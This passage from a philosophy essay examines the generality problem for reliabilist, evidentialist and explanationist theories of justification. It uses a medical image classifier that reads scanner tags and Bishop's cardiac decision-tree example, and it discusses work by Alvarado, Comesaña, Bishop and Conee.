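*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and when *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. It uses an irrelevant feature in its calculation, yet it would be hard to say what is wrong with believing it.

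*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) includes among its challenges the idea that an artifact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A deflationist can agree in one sense, because S's accuracy depends on both its mechanism and how the nurses work. But it doesn't follow that the mechanism matters for justification beyond its effect on S's accuracy.

The man who multiplies by adding is a harder case for the deflationist. Suppose nobody ever asks him for any product except 2 × 2. He is then right every time on every realistic reference class, but he still seems unjustified. The deflationist could reply that he would get 3 × 4 wrong, but she then has to explain why a question nobody will ask him counts. The natural answer is that it shows he isn't really multiplying. She would then be using his mechanism to choose the reference class, when the class was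 supposed to explain what is wrong with the mechanism.

The same difficulty arises if she counts scans with swapped tags against S but not scans with swapped lungs against C, because that assumes a classifier ought to read the lungs. She can always imagine a class on which a shortcut fails, so finding one does little to support her argument. It would be more consistent to leave such classes out and accept that beliefs based on the stable tag are justified. She would then have to accept the same about the man who adds, which seems less plausible, perhaps partly because it is hard to think about him without imagining that someone asks him for 3 × 4.

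### Whether rival theories avoid the choice

Two philosophers have argued that the generality problem isn't only a problem for reliabilists, although, as Lyons points out, they mean different things by this. Comesaña argues that evidentialists also need an account of basing. Suppose a radiologist knows S's record but believes its output only because she likes the design of the screen. An evidentialist will want to say her belief isn't well founded, even though she has good evidence for it. Comesaña thinks explaining why is intuitively the same problem as typing processes. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that an evidentialist has to choose between hospitals, since how the radiologist came to believe S doesn't depend on how often S is right elsewhere.

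*Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop 2009) bears more directly on the choice of range, and its example involves a simple classifier. Sandra, a doctor, has to judge whether Sam, who has had a heart attack, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a published decision tree that does better than doctors. If Sam's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or lower, he is at high risk. If it was above 91 and he is 62.5 or younger, he is at low risk. If it was above 91 and he is older than that, he is at high risk only if he has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The tree puts Sam at low risk, and Sandra believes it.

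Sandra's belief seems justified because she knows that the tree is reliable and that she used it. Bishop argues that every plausible theory has to allow for this kind of justification, and so has to explain why the tree's reliability matters more than that of the countless other types her reasoning belongs to. Sandra's choice to think of her reasoning as using the tree isn't enough to explain this, as Bishop's example of Paula shows. Paula spends an afternoon doing thousands of correct sums and then five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by saying they came from the process "beliefs I formed between noon and five", which is extremely reliable.

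The same question arises about the range. If the tree's record comes from one hospital and Sam is in another, then whatever theory of justification Sandra holds, she has to decide whether that record supports a belief about him.

Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied that an evidentialist can account for Bishop's examples without facing the generality problem. Evidentialists have one advantage over reliabilists, since they don't need a correct reference class that exists whether or not anyone knows about it. In the two-hospital network, for example, a doctor at the small hospital has good evidence for what S reports until an audit shows that S does badly there. Evidentialists already accept that justification depends on what people have found out, which is awkward for a reliabilist to allow.

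Evidentialists still have to choose between figures when the evidence includes several. Suppose the doctor knows that S is right about 94 per cent of patients over 70 across the network and 50 per cent of patients at her hospital. Her patient is 75, and nobody has figures for people over 70 at her hospital. The evidence seems to support 50 per cent, but only because S reads the tag, her hospital assigns scanners at random, and age doesn't change either fact. To choose between the figures, then, the doctor needs to know why S is right when it is right.

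That may favor explanationists, who hold that evidence supports whatever best explains it. On a definition published by the book-discussion site Syndicate, a person is justified in believing something if it is part of, or follows logically from, the best explanation available to her of the mental states that make up her evidence. The patient's disease helps explain what the doctor sees on the screen at the large hospital, where it led a nurse to choose scanner A, but not at the small hospital.

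This gives good verdicts about both hospitals, and it explains why a tag that good nurses assign is better than one that matches by coincidence. But the tag often has a competing explanation, for example that a healthy patient had a cough from a cold. To decide whether disease explains the tag better, the doctor needs to know how often nurses send healthy people with coughs to scanner A, and that rate may differ by hospital, season or age group. She therefore still has to choose a reference class, though only from those she knows something about.

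Because the definition refers to the best explanation available to the doctor, her belief can be justified even when that explanation is mistaken. If a doctor at the small hospital has good reason to believe, wrongly, that nurses there choose the scanners, the disease is part of the best explanation she has, and an explanationist will count her belief as justified even though S does no better than chance there. A reliabilist can deny that she is justified, but only by first choosing her own hospital as the reference class.
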